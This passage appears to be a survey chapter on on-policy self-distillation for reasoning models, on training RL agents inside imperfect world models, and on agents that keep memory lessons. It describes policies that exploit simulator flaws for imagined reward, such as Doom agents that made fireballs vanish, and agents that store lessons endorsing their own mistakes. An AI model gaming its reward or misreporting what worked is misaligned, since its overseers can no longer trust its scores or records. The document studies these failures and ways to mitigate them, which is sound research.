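In *Rethinking On-Policy Self-Distillation for Thinking Models*, Kaur, Ri and colleagues (2026) had two teachers score the same attempts, one with information about the answer and one without. In some passages, the informed teacher discouraged "Wait" straight after a mistake, where one might expect it to encourage the word. In an attempt that ended at a wrong answer, the student wrote "But wait", and the informed teacher gave those two words about 1/7 and 1/144 of the probability the student gave them. In an attempt that reached the right answer, the informed teacher gave one "but" a probability more than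 300,000 times lower than the student did.

A likely reason is that following a solution is easier than using it to find a mistake. In *Privileged Information Does Not Guarantee Privileged Guidance*, Qiu and Agarwal (2026) cut off attempts just after an error and had Qwen3 teachers continue them. Seeing the solution raised the share of attempts that recovered by 22.5 to 26 percentage points. But when asked whether a partial attempt was correct so far, the same teachers flagged only 13% to 25.5% of the faulty ones. That test measured stated judgements, which may differ from the token probabilities used in training.

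Students can also learn to refer to the solution itself. *Steering the Teacher* (Chen, Liu et al., 2026) describes students that justify a step by citing a reference solution they cannot see.

### How much the teacher saw

In *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?* (March 2026), Kim, Luo and colleagues first measured how help changes a model's writing. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B answered 100 mathematics problems that it normally solved in one to four of eight attempts. The researchers counted ten words that express uncertainty, including "wait", "perhaps" and "check". They ranked four amounts of help by how much each reduces uncertainty about the correct response:

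information = H(y* | x) − H(y* | x, c)

H is entropy, y* is an ideal correct response, x is the problem and c is the extra text. The table lists the four from least to most informative.

| What the model saw besides the problem | Accuracy | Average length in tokens | Uncertainty words per answer | Uncertainty words per 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 30% | 13,054 | 182.5 | 14.0 |
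| A solution without its thinking | 78% | 12,036 | 159.8 | 13.3 |
| An answer written with the full solution in view | 95% | 2,808 | 24.1 | 8.6 |
| The full solution, including its thinking | 98% | 1,873 | 8.8 | 4.7 |

The last column shows that shorter answers account for only part of the loss.

Kim and colleagues then fine-tuned the model on 800 correct answers written without help, and separately on 800 correct answers written with the full solution in view. Accuracy on AIME 2024 went from 54.8% to 51.0% after training on the unaided answers, and fell to 20.2% after training on the guided ones. On MATH-500, it went from 92.2% to 90.9% with the unaided answers and to 65.5% with the guided ones. A filter that accepted only correct answers would have kept every example in both sets.

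The guided answers were also about six times shorter, so the missing words may not be the whole cause. Kim and colleagues also ran GRPO with a penalty on the ten words. Answers became shorter and accuracy fell, but by less than under self-distillation. The words therefore seem to matter, though this test does not fully separate their effect from that of length either.

The researchers ran on-policy training on about 14,000 mathematics problems, using a version of the method called SDPO. With the full solution in the teacher's prompt, accuracy on AIME 2024 fell by 41% in relative terms for the DeepSeek model, 46% for Qwen3-1.7B and 12% for Qwen3-8B, with thinking turned on in both Qwen models. GRPO raised the DeepSeek model's accuracy from 54.7% to 56.0%. Hiding the thinking part of the solution from the teacher made the drop in accuracy smaller.

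Self-distillation changed more than the DeepSeek model's wording. Its average entropy per token fell from 0.378 to 0.248, so it became more certain as it became less accurate. When Qwen3-1.7B grew overconfident in plain self-training, its accuracy barely changed. On one problem about filling a grid with digits, the self-distilled model found that each column had to add up to 9, multiplied 10 × 10 × 10 and answered 1,000. The version trained with GRPO also applied the remaining condition and got the right answer, 45.

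Asking the teacher to express more uncertainty helped only slightly. Letting its weights slowly follow the student's made the loss worse, because a more confident student produces a more confident teacher.

### Why narrow tasks can improve

Earlier experiments with SDPO produced shorter and more accurate answers in science, tool use and programming. Kim and colleagues attribute the difference to task coverage, the range of problems a model must handle. The chemistry set contains 2,400 questions but only six main types, all of which appear in both training and testing. The programming experiments used the same 131 problems for training and testing. The mathematics models trained on thousands of varied problems and were then tested on competitions they had not seen.

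To test this explanation, Kim and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B, with thinking turned off, on between 1 and 512 mathematics problems. With 128 or fewer problems, self-distillation quickly reached high scores on the training problems, and its answers were up to eight times shorter. With 512, it fell behind GRPO. On unseen competition problems, scores fell more when the training set was smaller. A developer who tests only on familiar kinds of question could therefore record an improvement while the model gets worse at unfamiliar ones.

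### Is the solution to blame?

Kaur and colleagues found losses of 0.8 to 6.4 percentage points in all five thinking models they trained on mathematics with full solutions. They also separated the effect of the solution from that of distillation. A larger teacher, Qwen3-8B, raised Qwen3-1.7B's average accuracy from 37.2% to 39.2% when the teacher saw only the problem, but lowered it to 35.0% when the teacher also saw the solution.

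The evidence that training makes models drop certain words is weaker. Across 7,200 pairs of answers from before and after training, words for checking became 17% rarer per 1,000 tokens, and words for hedging or backtracking became less than 5% rarer. Kaur and colleagues do not claim that the change in wording caused the fall in accuracy.

Whether the student trains with thinking on also matters. In *Self-Distillation Zero* (2026), Qwen3-4B lost 8.3 to 10.8 points on three competitions when the student trained with thinking on, but largely kept its accuracy when it trained with thinking off. Both versions used thinking at test time.

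Robert and Qader, whose review covers work up to August 2026, attribute these findings to one mechanism, in which the teacher penalises deliberation and rewards tokens that the solution already implies. They conclude that extra information helps only if the student could work it out for itself at test time. They add that no study has yet used this rule to predict which information will do harm.

They also describe a bias towards methods the model already favours. If the teacher's solution is a successful attempt drawn from the student, it will usually use the student's most common method, so training does little to reinforce rarer correct methods. In one experiment they cite, training this way raised Qwen3-8B's average accuracy from 71.9% to 73.4% but cut the share of problems it solved at least once in 16 attempts from 83.6% to 78.5%.

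The September 2026 diagnosis by Li and colleagues disputes part of the hindsight account. They compared three kinds of extra text across five models:

| Teacher also saw | Change in accuracy, 256-token attempts | Change in accuracy, 1,024-token attempts |
|---|---|---|
| The full solution | +0.9 points | −1.0 points |
| A solution to an unrelated problem | −0.7 points | −1.0 points |
| The final answer only | −3.7 points | −5.0 points |

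With longer attempts, showing the teacher an unrelated solution did as much harm as showing it the right one, even though an unrelated solution gives no hindsight about the problem. Wrong answers did about as well as correct ones. Qwen3-1.7B rose from 34.0% to 39.9% when its teacher saw correct whole-number answers and to 42.2% when it saw wrong ones. OLMo-3-7B-Think fell from 63.5% to 57.4% with correct answers and to 58.9% with wrong ones. The trained models' answers also grew longer on average, whereas Kim and colleagues and Kaur and colleagues had found that answers got shorter.

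These results suggest that some of the effect comes simply from changing the teacher's prompt. They don't settle how much to tell the teacher. Kaur and colleagues found that showing it only the final answer did less damage than showing it a full solution, while Li and colleagues found the reverse.

Some models did improve. With 256-token attempts, Li and colleagues measured gains of 4.1 points for Qwen3-1.7B and 3.4 for OLMo-3-7B-Instruct, but with longer attempts each gained only 1.3. The tests had only 120 questions and the training runs used one seed, so differences of a point or two may be due to chance. *Learning from Self-Generated Responses* (Pan, Wei and colleagues, 2026) used a broader set of eleven benchmarks. Training guided by solutions from a larger model, Llama 3.3 70B, raised Qwen3-4B's average from 61.6% to 65.0% but left Qwen3-8B at 74.6%.

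A student can improve without learning from the solution its teacher saw. Qiu and Agarwal got their largest gains when a teacher with thinking turned on trained a student with thinking turned off. In that setup, teachers that saw only the problem did better than teachers that also saw the solution, by 15.2 points for Qwen3-4B and 8.6 for Qwen3-8B. The students probably learned to reproduce some of the model's thinking mode in their ordinary answers. A developer can check for this by repeating the run without the solution, changing nothing else.

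### Weakening the hindsight signal

*Purified OPSD* (2026) removes the part of the signal that comes from the answer alone. A second teacher is given the solution without the problem, so its predictions cannot come from understanding the problem. The method discounts this part of the signal and applies the rest to the starting model's own probabilities. It still requires a solution for every problem, and in Qiu and Agarwal's version the frozen model makes three passes over each attempt.

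This remedy has the best support, because a separate group tested it. With thinking turned on for both teacher and student, Qiu and Agarwal found that standard self-distillation left three Qwen3 models 1.9 to 3.6 points below their starting accuracy, while the purified version left them 0.7 to 1.9 points above it. On OLMo-3-7B-Think, they kept the same loss formula and changed only the teacher's target. Accuracy fell from 55.8% to 52.4% with the standard target and rose to 58.5% with the purified one, which was better in all three seeds. These gains depend on the solution, since a teacher without it would have matched the student and provided no training signal.

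A developer can instead give the teacher a rubric, a list of criteria that a good answer should meet. Several lines of reasoning can satisfy the same criteria, so a rubric pushes the teacher less towards any one of them. But each question needs its own rubric, and Robert and Qader report that hand-written rubrics work much better than model-generated ones. They find that the approach preserves variety but adds little accuracy. Pan and colleagues also found small gains. Rubrics raised Qwen3-4B's average by 1.1 points, compared with 3.4 for full solutions, and Qwen3-8B's by 0.2.

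DemoPSD keeps the full solution but follows the teacher less at tokens where the teacher's and student's probabilities differ sharply. It needs no rubric, and ordinary self-distillation already computes both sets of probabilities. According to Robert and Qader, it outperformed both GRPO and SDPO, but they cite no independent test. The rule risks weakening corrections the student needs, because a large disagreement can mean either that the solution has distorted the teacher or that the student is wrong. The size of the disagreement alone cannot distinguish the two, and Li and colleagues found that the average divergence before training did not predict whether a model would improve.

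Chen and colleagues propose steering the teacher to address the source of the disagreement. They find directions in the model's activations that correspond to citing the reference and to reconsidering a step, then suppress the first and strengthen the second while the teacher scores the student's output. This requires access to the activations, but the student needs no steering. In their tests on AIME and HMMT, another school mathematics competition, the student was more accurate than with standard self-distillation, and how often it reconsidered steps and cited an unseen reference returned to the starting model's levels.

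## Training on imagined experience

The language models discussed so far learned from text that they wrote or graded. An agent that plays a game or controls a robot can also learn by practising inside a world model, a learned simulator of its environment. Simulated trials need only computing time, whereas real ones are slow and can break a robot. But when the agent searches for high reward in the simulator, it also finds actions for which the simulator predicts more reward than they would really earn.

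### The Dyna pattern

Most of these systems descend from Dyna, an architecture that Richard Sutton proposed in 1990. One round has four steps:

1. The agent acts in the real environment and stores each state, action, reward and next state.
2. The world model trains on the stored data to predict the next state and the reward.
3. The policy (the agent's rule for choosing actions) acts inside the world model, which supplies the consequences. The result is an imagined rollout.
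4. The policy trains on imagined rollouts, alone or mixed with real data, and the next round begins.

In the simplest version, Dyna-Q, the agent keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the total reward it will collect after taking action *a* in state *s*. Rewards further in the future count for less, by a discount factor γ per step. After every real or imagined step, the agent moves its estimate towards a target:

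target = r + γ × (the highest Q(s′, a′) over all actions a′)

Here r is the reward and s′ the next state. The value of one state therefore depends on the estimated value of the next.

The survey *Physical AI* (2026) describes current systems that train on imagined experience. DreamerV3 learns a world model from real experience and updates its policy on imagined rollouts. Dreamer 4 learns long tasks in Minecraft from a fixed set of recordings. DayDreamer runs on physical robots and keeps collecting real experience with its latest policy.

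In this loop, the maximisation selects actions, because training makes those with the highest imagined return more common. No judge accepts or rejects rollouts.

### Why the chosen action looks better than it is

Suppose an agent has four actions, each truly worth 10 points. Its estimate for each action is either 1 point too high or 1 point too low, with equal probability and independently of the others. Every estimate is right on average. The agent picks the highest, which is 11 unless all four are too low, so the expected estimate for the chosen action is

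(15/16) × 11 + (1/16) × 9 = 10.875

The agent expects 0.875 points more than it will get, although no single estimate is biased. Auction theorists know this effect as the winner's curse. It grows with the number of options. If the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 point, the average excess is:

| Equally good actions | Average excess of the best estimate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
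| 2 | 0.56 |
| 4 | 1.03 |
| 10 | 1.54 |
| 100 | 2.51 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 |

The excess also adds up over time. If the agent faces four such actions at every step, and the errors are in the predicted rewards, it overestimates its reward by 0.875 points per step. With γ = 0.9, the discounted weights of all future steps sum to 10, so the imagined return is 8.75 points too high.

So far the agent loses nothing, because the actions are equally good. Now suppose that one well-tested action is worth 10 points and 20 untested ones are worth 8.5 each, and that the estimates for the untested ones again have bell-curve errors. In 75% of cases, at least one untested action looks better than the tested one. The agent then chooses an untested action and loses 1.5 points.

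The errors do this harm only if they persist. Timor, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2026), in *On Training in Imagination*, prove that fresh random noise in each reward leaves the average policy update unchanged, as long as the noise averages zero. The extra variance shrinks as the number of rollouts grows. A learned reward model, however, makes the same error each time the agent takes the same action in the same state. Averaging over K rollouts then gives

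expected squared error of the update = variance / K + (size of the bias in the update)²

More rollouts shrink only the first term. A developer who generates more imagined data from the same flawed model gets a more precise estimate of the wrong update. (The proof isolates reward errors by assuming exact dynamics, meaning that the next states are right.)

### A policy that won only in its simulator

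*World Models* (Ha and Schmidhuber, 2018) documented an early case. The agent played a scenario from the video game Doom in which monsters across a room shoot fireballs and the player has to dodge them. The score is the number of time steps survived, up to 2,100, or about a minute.

"World Models" recorded 10,000 games of random play and used them to train two networks. One learned to compress each frame into 64 numbers, and the other learned to predict the next 64 numbers and whether the player dies. The paper used these predictions as a simulator, trained a small policy of 1,088 parameters entirely inside it, and then tested the policy in the real game.

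In early runs, the policy learned movements that sometimes kept the simulated monsters from ever firing. When a fireball started to form, certain movements made it vanish. Neither trick works in the real game. Ha and Schmidhuber explain that a policy can reach states unlike any in the training data, where the simulator's predictions are wrong. Their policy also had access to the simulator's internal memory, which made the simulator easier to exploit.

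Their remedy was to make the simulator more random. A temperature setting controls how widely it samples from its predicted outcomes. They trained a policy at each of five temperatures:

| Temperature | Score in the simulator | Score in the real game | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 | +1,893 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 | +1,864 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 | +277 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 | −174 |
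| 1.30 | 732 | 753 | −21 |

A policy that moves at random scores 210 in the real game, so the two policies with nearly perfect imagined scores had learned nothing useful. A developer who chose the temperature by imagined score would have picked 0.10, the setting with the lowest score in the real game.

At a temperature of 0.10, the simulator was almost deterministic and produced no fireballs whatever the player did. The policy had nothing to dodge, so its result is not quite an exploit. At 1.15, fireballs moved less predictably than in the real game, and a policy that could survive them did better in the real game. At 1.30, the simulated game was too hard to learn well. Finding the best setting required tests in the real game, where scores varied widely between games, with a standard deviation of 556 steps at 1.15.

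### How far ahead a model can be trusted

A better simulator reduces the problem but does not remove it. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) defines a world model as exploitable if one policy scores higher than another in the model but lower in reality. The paper proves that when the agent can vary its action probabilities continuously, every imperfect model is exploitable unless it ranks all policies correctly or rates them all the same. This holds even if the agent considers only policies close to the best.

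The theorem shows that a wrong ranking exists, not that training will find it or that the loss will be large. The paper therefore also asks when the real environment and the model can disagree by more than a tolerance ε in each direction. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, they cannot as long as the planning horizon, 1/(1 − γ), is at most

H = [(1 + ε) + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ)] / 2

Here δ is the largest gap between the real and predicted probabilities of what happens next, over all states and actions. It is measured as total variation distance, which runs from 0 for identical predictions to 1 for predictions with no possible outcomes in common. With δ = 0.01 and a tolerance of one full step's reward, the safe horizon is 11 steps. Reducing δ a hundredfold, to 0.0001, extends it only to 101 steps. The proof covers environments with finitely many states and actions, and the formula describes the worst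 case.

Timor and colleagues separate the contributions of the two kinds of model error. For a given policy,

|real return − imagined return| ≤ ε_rew / (1 − γ) + C × ε_dyn

C = γ L_r (1 + L_π) / [(1 − γ)(1 − γ L_f (1 + L_π))]

ε_rew and ε_dyn are the largest one-step errors in the reward and the next state. The constants L_r, L_π and L_f limit how sharply the reward, the policy and the next state can change with their inputs. A reward error affects only one step, but a state error shifts every later state and action. With γ = 0.9, L_r = 1, L_π = 0.25 and L_f = 0.8, the coefficient of ε_rew is 10 and that of ε_dyn is 112.5.

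The bound held in all 525 numerical tests but was usually very loose, with a median of about 65 times the actual gap. It applies only if γ L_f (1 + L_π) is below 1, which excludes systems where small differences grow quickly.

Both results favour short rollouts. MBPO (model-based policy optimisation), a widely used method from 2019, starts short rollouts from real stored states, so errors build up over only a few steps. *Dream-MPC* (2026) describes an agent that uses its world model to plan a short way ahead and replans after every real step. On a task of swinging up a two-link pendulum, predicted and actual returns differed little over three seeds with ten test episodes each. The suggested reasons are the short horizon and the replanning. However, an agent that uses short rollouts must estimate the value of everything after the last step, and that estimate can also be wrong.

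### Values from states that cannot occur

Aminmansour, Jafferjee and colleagues studied errors of this kind in *Mitigating Value Hallucination in Dyna-Style Planning via Multistep Predecessor Models* (2024). Their Hallucinated Value Hypothesis is that learning suffers when an agent updates the values of real states towards the values of simulated ones. A simulated state may be impossible to reach, in which case the agent never visits it and real experience never corrects its value.

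Their main example, Borderworld, is a grid with a goal in the centre and a border that the agent cannot enter. Reaching the goal earns a reward of 1 and everything else earns 0. The world model is accurate except that it predicts the agent can walk into the border. The agent starts with a value of 1 for every state, including those in the border.

Suppose the agent is next to the western border, ten moves from the goal, and γ is 0.9. The best real route is worth 0.9⁹, or 0.39. The model predicts that moving west leads into the border, where the value is still 1, so the target for moving west is 0 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.9. Because this is higher than 0.39, the agent keeps walking into the border.

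In a run of 250,000 steps, three versions of Dyna that updated the values of real states towards those of simulated ones collected some reward early on and then stopped improving. Aminmansour and colleagues avoided this problem by using a *predecessor model*, which starts from a real state and generates states that could have led to it. The agent then updates the values of those simulated states towards the value of the real one. If the model generates an impossible state, the agent changes that state's value but does not use it as a target for updating real states. Two versions that worked this way learned to reach the goal.

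The researchers had built the flaw into Borderworld, so they also tested three standard tasks with world models learned from data. In Catcher and Puddleworld, the three forward or mixed versions did worse than plain Q-learning, which uses no imagined data. The version that ran backwards over several steps did best in all three tasks. In Cartpole, where the agent balances a pole, most versions beat Q-learning, so updating towards simulated states isn't always harmful.

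Continuing to train the world model on new real data helped only partly. The agent visits areas it overvalues, where new data can correct the model, but it avoids areas it undervalues and so never collects the data that would correct those errors. The backward model also has a weakness, because which state came before depends on how the agent behaves. Aminmansour and colleagues partly avoided this by collecting the initial data with a fixed policy.

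### When synthetic rollouts made agents worse

MBPO became known for its results on OpenAI Gym, a set of simulated control tasks. Barkley and Fridovich-Keil (2025), in *Stealing That Free Lunch*, compared it with soft actor-critic (SAC), the method it builds on, which learns only from real data. MBPO matched or beat SAC on six Gym tasks. They then tested both on 15 similar tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite, which uses the same physics engine. Synthetic data made learning worse on most of these. On six of these, MBPO never improved on its random starting policy.

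The tests used single-step rollouts, so rollout length did not cause the failures. On a task where a simulated human has to stand up, even a small share of synthetic data severely reduced performance. Barkley and Fridovich-Keil then replaced the learned model with the real simulator. MBPO could then learn on tasks where it had failed completely, but in four of the six environments tested it still did not consistently learn faster than SAC. They tried several other remedies, including larger models and periodic resets of the networks, and concluded that the gap was fundamental.

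Their own follow-up, *A Forensic Analysis of Synthetic Data in RL* (Barkley and Fridovich-Keil, 2025), found two causes that could be fixed:

- **Mismatched scales.** MBPO's world model predicts the change in state and the reward together, with one loss for both. Because the numbers were on different scales, the model learned the rewards poorly and predicted values near zero. Synthetic data made up 95% of each training batch, so the agent learned that nothing was worth much.
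- **Predicting changes.** The model predicted the difference between one state and the next. This works well when states change smoothly, but on the failing tasks it made predictions much more uncertain.

The fix was to rescale states and rewards separately and to predict the next state directly. Neither change was enough alone. Together they raised MBPO above SAC on five of the seven tasks where it had failed by the later count, and kept its good results on Gym. Two tasks with a hopping robot remained unsolved, though removing a contact sensor whose readings jump abruptly let the agent match SAC on one of them.

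These errors in the world model made the agent's prospects look worse than they were. They were harder to correct than flattering errors because, as Barkley and Fridovich-Keil point out, the agent has to try something it expects to be bad.

Two later methods, M2AC and MACURA, guard against excessive optimism by discarding synthetic data when the model is uncertain. M2AC also lowers the reward for uncertain steps. Both still failed on the standing task until Barkley and Fridovich-Keil applied the same fix. The model's predicted rewards were already too low, so lowering them further was unlikely to help.

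### Optimism that real data can correct

In *Optimistic World Models*, Mete, Sheikh and colleagues (2026) deliberately bias the world model towards high reward to address a weakness in ordinary estimation.

Suppose an agent can take route A, worth 5 points, or route B, worth 8, but early bad luck has left it with an estimate of 4 for B. It always takes A and gets the 5 points it predicted. Its world model fits the new data perfectly and its policy is the best one under that model, so more data from route A will not reveal that the agent is missing 3 points every time.

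Control theorists call this the closed-loop identification problem. The agent learns what happens under its own policy but not under others. It tests its overestimates but not its underestimates, so its remaining errors tend to understate what it could achieve.

Kumar and Becker proposed a counter-bias in 1982, called reward-biased maximum likelihood estimation. At time t, the agent chooses the model p that maximises

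α(t) × (best return possible under p) + (1/t) × Σ log p(observed transitions)

The second term measures how well the model fits the data. Without data on route B, a model that values it at 4 fits as well as one that values it at 8. The first term favours the model that values it at 8, so the agent tries B. If B is worth 8, the agent keeps using it. If B is worth only 4, the results make the optimistic model fit less well until the agent returns to A.

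The weight α(t) must shrink towards zero so that the data eventually outweigh the optimism, but more slowly than 1/t, so that the optimism lasts long enough to overcome early bad luck. Kumar and Becker proved that under these conditions, averaged over time, the model converges to the truth and the policy to an optimal one.

Mete and colleagues adapted the idea to neural networks by adding a term to the world model's usual loss:

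optimistic loss = −α × Σ A × log p(s′ | s, a) − η × Σ H(p)

The sums run over the steps of an imagined rollout. The advantage A is positive when the rollout goes better than the agent's value estimate. Minimising the loss then makes the world model more likely to predict the same next state in future rollouts, whereas an ordinary policy update would make the agent more likely to repeat the action. H is the entropy of the predicted outcomes, and the entropy term, weighted by η, keeps the model from settling on a single outcome. The world model still trains on real data with its usual loss, which limits how optimistic its predictions can become.

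The optimistic loss raised DreamerV3's mean score on Atari100K from 97.45% to 152.68% over ten seeds. Atari100K is a benchmark of 26 video games with about two hours of play per game. Scores are scaled so that random play is 0% and a human player is 100%.

Nearly all of the 55-percentage-point gain comes from two games. Based on the published scores, Krull accounts for about 31 points and Up N Down for 23. Across the other 24 games, the mean rose only from 70% to 72%. The median game scored about 23% with either method. Krull's mean doubled, but its median across runs fell from 8,955 to 7,215, so a few very good runs raised the average. The improvement in Up N Down is better supported, since its median rose from 14,185 to 51,325.

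The method was designed for tasks where rewards are rare, and performance improved on several of them. In Private Eye, a detective game, the mean score was nearly twice DreamerV3's after 40 million steps. Optimism also helped on two control tasks that reward the agent only for success. With another world model, STORM, the mean Atari score rose from 75.9% to 80.7%.

The optimism has to be mild. The main experiments used α = 0.0001, and raising α to 0.1 severely reduced performance. The convergence proof requires α to shrink over time, so it does not apply to these experiments, which kept α constant.

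Optimism helped here because the agent could test its value estimates by acting on them. In Borderworld, the agent's values were also optimistic, but it could never enter the border to correct them. An agent that learns only from old recordings has the same problem with every action the recordings leave out.

### Choosing between safeguards

Developers who cannot collect new data usually prefer pessimistic estimates. One approach subtracts a penalty proportional to the uncertainty of an action's estimated value. In the earlier example with 20 untested actions, a penalty of two standard deviations cuts the chance of choosing a worse action from 75% to under 1%. But with the same penalty, an untested action really worth 11 points would look better than the tested one only 16% of the time. MOReL, a method for learning from fixed data, is stricter and treats highly uncertain transitions as dead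 ends.

Pessimism requires a measure of uncertainty, which often comes from an ensemble of separately trained world models. Where the models disagree, at least some must be wrong. Averaging them also reduces independent errors. In the same example, averaging five models with independent errors again brings the chance of choosing a worse action below 1%, but if the models share half of their error variance, the chance is still about 41%. Models with shared errors may agree on a wrong answer, which makes the uncertainty look small. MBPO already used an ensemble of seven networks, but all seven had the same mismatched scales.

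Short rollouts limit how far errors spread, with little downside, but they cannot correct a prediction that is wrong at the first step. Fresh real data can correct it if the policy visits the states where the model is wrong. DayDreamer collects real data constantly, which suits this purpose, though every new trial takes robot time and some may be dangerous. Mild optimism is reasonable where such trials are safe, because it sends the agent to states where data are missing. If a single bad trial could cause serious damage, a developer has reason to choose pessimism and accept that the agent will miss some opportunities.

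A budget for real data also has to be split between recording transitions, which show what happens next, and labelling rewards, which may require paid experts. In a synthetic control task, Timor and colleagues found that ten times as much data cut the squared error in predicted rewards to about a ninth, but cut the error in predicted states by only 22%. If both trends continue, a larger share of the budget should go to transitions without reward labels as the budget grows. Their formula for the exact split is less useful in practice because, with the constants from their theory, it overestimated the best ratio of transitions to labels by a factor of about 2,000 in a typical test.

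## Agents that write their own record of what worked

An agent can also learn from real experience without any training, by writing notes after each task and reading them before the next. This suits agents built on large language models, because retraining is expensive and many developers have no access to the weights. ReasoningBank, a memory system that several recent studies use as a baseline, works in four steps:

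1. The agent attempts a task, and the system logs its actions and their results.
2. The model judges whether the attempt succeeded.
3. The model turns the log into up to three short lessons, following one set of instructions after a success and another after a failure.
4. Before a later task, the system finds lessons from similar tasks and adds them to the model's prompt.

As in training, an agent's past output shapes its future output. Each lesson the agent writes is a candidate, and the selector is the rule for deciding whether to store it. Retrieval is a second round of selection, since a stored lesson has no effect until the agent retrieves it for a later task.

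The weights never change, so a developer can read the record, correct it or delete entries. But a lesson takes full effect the next time the agent retrieves it, whereas a single training example usually changes a model very little.

### Luck recorded as skill

Suppose an agent has 20 strategies that each succeed half the time, and it tries each one three times. Any one strategy succeeds every time with probability (1/2)³ = 1/8, so

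P(at least one perfect record) = 1 − (7/8)²⁰ = 0.93

Suppose an agent tries 20 strategies three times each, and every strategy has a 50% chance of success on each trial. On average, 2.5 strategies get a perfect record, and the agent stores them in memory as reliable. The agent has judged every outcome correctly, and the error comes from picking the best of many small samples, as with overestimated actions in a simulator. Lucky strategies can also make a better one hard to identify. If one of the 20 succeeds 80% of the time, it has about an even chance of a perfect record, but the other 19 still produce 2.4 perfect records on average. If all 20 have a 50% success rate, increasing the trials per strategy from three to ten lowers the chance of at least one perfect record from 93% to 2%.

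Another 2.5 strategies fail all three times, and the agent records them as useless. Such underestimates are harder to correct because the agent stops testing those strategies. In *Is this machine playing?*, Cloos, Norelli and colleagues (2026) left AI coding agents on a simulated island for 30 hours with text files as memory and no assigned task. One agent had recorded as fact that it could not place a certain rock, and found out it was wrong only when it happened to try again at a greater height. The agents rarely deleted entries. When the researchers removed a false belief from memory, performance on later tests improved.

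*Lessons from Luck* (Nakayashiki, 2026) directly tested whether chance outcomes affect later decisions. The October 2026 experiment used 256 invented office tasks, such as exporting sales records. Each task had two interchangeable tools. One had a logged success rate of 80% to 93%, the other 50% to 70%. A scripted agent used one tool, and the experiment assigned the run a success or a temporary failure. A model then followed ReasoningBank's instructions to write a lesson from that run. In a fresh session, the same model saw the full log, the result of the previous run and one memory item, and chose a tool for the next run. Eleven models gave 90,084 answers.

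After the better tool failed by chance, models that read the lesson about the failure chose the worse tool 11.6% of the time. That rate was 0.4% when an irrelevant note replaced the lesson, and also 0.4% when the lesson came from an otherwise identical run that had succeeded. The log and the previous result already provided all the evidence in the lesson.

Some of these choices were defensible, because a recent failure can indicate a continuing fault. In half of the tasks, failures were independent one-off events according to the log, so this defence does not apply. The effect was 4.2 percentage points in those tasks and 18.1 points in the other half.

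Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol never chose the worse tool after reading a lesson about a chance failure, while Qwen 3.8 Max did so 39.1% of the time. In one case, Qwen wrote a lesson recommending a switch to the other backup tool if the first one failed during a run. In the next session, it followed this advice when first choosing a tool, before anything had failed.

Lucky successes had no detectable effect. After the worse tool had succeeded by chance, models chose it again 0.4% of the time with the lesson and 0.3% with the irrelevant note. The experiment confirms that agents can learn too much from bad luck, but it doesn't show the same for good luck. However, its models could see the results of at least 180 runs of each tool, and those results favoured the better tool. The finding about good luck may not apply to the agent with 20 strategies, which has only three trials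 of each.

Nakayashiki also tried two changes to the writing instructions. Adding three sentences that asked the writer to judge the decision by what was known beforehand cut the 11.6% to 7.5%. Using the same neutral instruction after successes and failures, and letting the writer say that nothing needed to change, cut it to 3.1%. Neither change helped every model. None of the failures in the tests came from a tool that had really broken, so these instructions might make an agent ignore a warning it needs.

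### Lessons that endorse the agent's own error

Sometimes an agent makes a mistake and then writes a lesson that recommends it. *Beyond Self-Reflection* (Zhu, Qi and colleagues, 2026) calls this the self-confirmation trap. In its example, an airline does not accept travel certificates as payment for changing a reservation. An agent tries to pay with one, and the system rejects it. The agent wrongly concludes that it performed the steps in the wrong order, and stores advice to reorder them and try the certificate again. It would have avoided the trap by accurately recording that the payment failed.

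One remedy, EDV ("execute, distill, verify"), divides the work among three models. Two each attempt the task twice, without seeing each other's work. The third compares the four logs and proposes lessons. The first two then separately check each lesson against the logs and the task rules, and the system stores it only if both approve.

Three annotators, who did not know which method had produced a lesson, checked lessons from a set of online retail tasks. The table also gives each method's success rate on retail tasks that played no part in building the memory:

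| How the system made its lessons | Lessons that endorsed an error | Success on new tasks |
|---|---|---|
| No memory | – | 82.2% |
| The agent reflects on one run | 22.0% | 82.3% |
| ReasoningBank, one run | 16.0% | 82.9% |
| ReasoningBank, four runs compared | 11.0% | 85.0% |
| EDV | 5.0% | 87.0% |

Zhu and colleagues do not report how many lessons the annotators checked, so the uncertainty in these percentages is unknown. They also did not measure the trap rate after each stage. The nearest evidence is the success rate on repeated retail tasks, which was 84.9% with four runs by one model, 85.9% with four runs by different models, 87.1% with EDV without the review, and 88.6% with the full method. Each stage seems to add a point or so, although the first two versions may have differed from EDV in other ways too.

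On a fixed set of lessons, 80% of them correct, the two reviewers approved 90% and 88% of the correct lessons (their true-positive rates) and 40% and 32% of the wrong ones (their false-positive rates). Requiring both to approve lowered these rates to 82% and 12%, and 96.5% of the stored lessons were correct. The 12% is close to the 12.8% expected if the reviewers had erred independently (0.40 × 0.32), whereas all three judges in Zhou's mathematics experiments tended to accept the same wrong answers. The results differ possibly because these reviewers could check each lesson against written rules and recorded tool responses. However, they had also made the attempts themselves and could still approve a misconception they shared.

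To find out whether bad lessons affect behaviour, Zhu and colleagues selected new tasks for which the system had retrieved a confirmed trap. They ran the agent 60 times under each of three conditions:

| What happened to the lesson | Agent repeated the error | Agent completed the task |
|---|---|---|
| Left in place | 50% | 40% |
| Removed | 30% | 55% |
| Corrected | 20% | 65% |

Without the lesson, the agent still made the error in 30% of runs, so the lesson reinforced a mistake the agent was already prone to make.

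Agents that have to diagnose their failures alone often record a mistake as good practice. In *Self-Evolving Agents Can Repair Failures but Struggle to Generalize from Them*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) let agents learn only from failed attempts, without telling them that the attempts had failed. The researchers then reviewed the changes that the agents made to their notes, skills or operating instructions. Depending on the task, 20% to 32% of the changes made by GPT-5.6 Sol credited an action that had contributed to the failure as good practice, as did 28% to 44% of those made by the smaller Qwen3.5-27B.

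### How errors outlast the lesson

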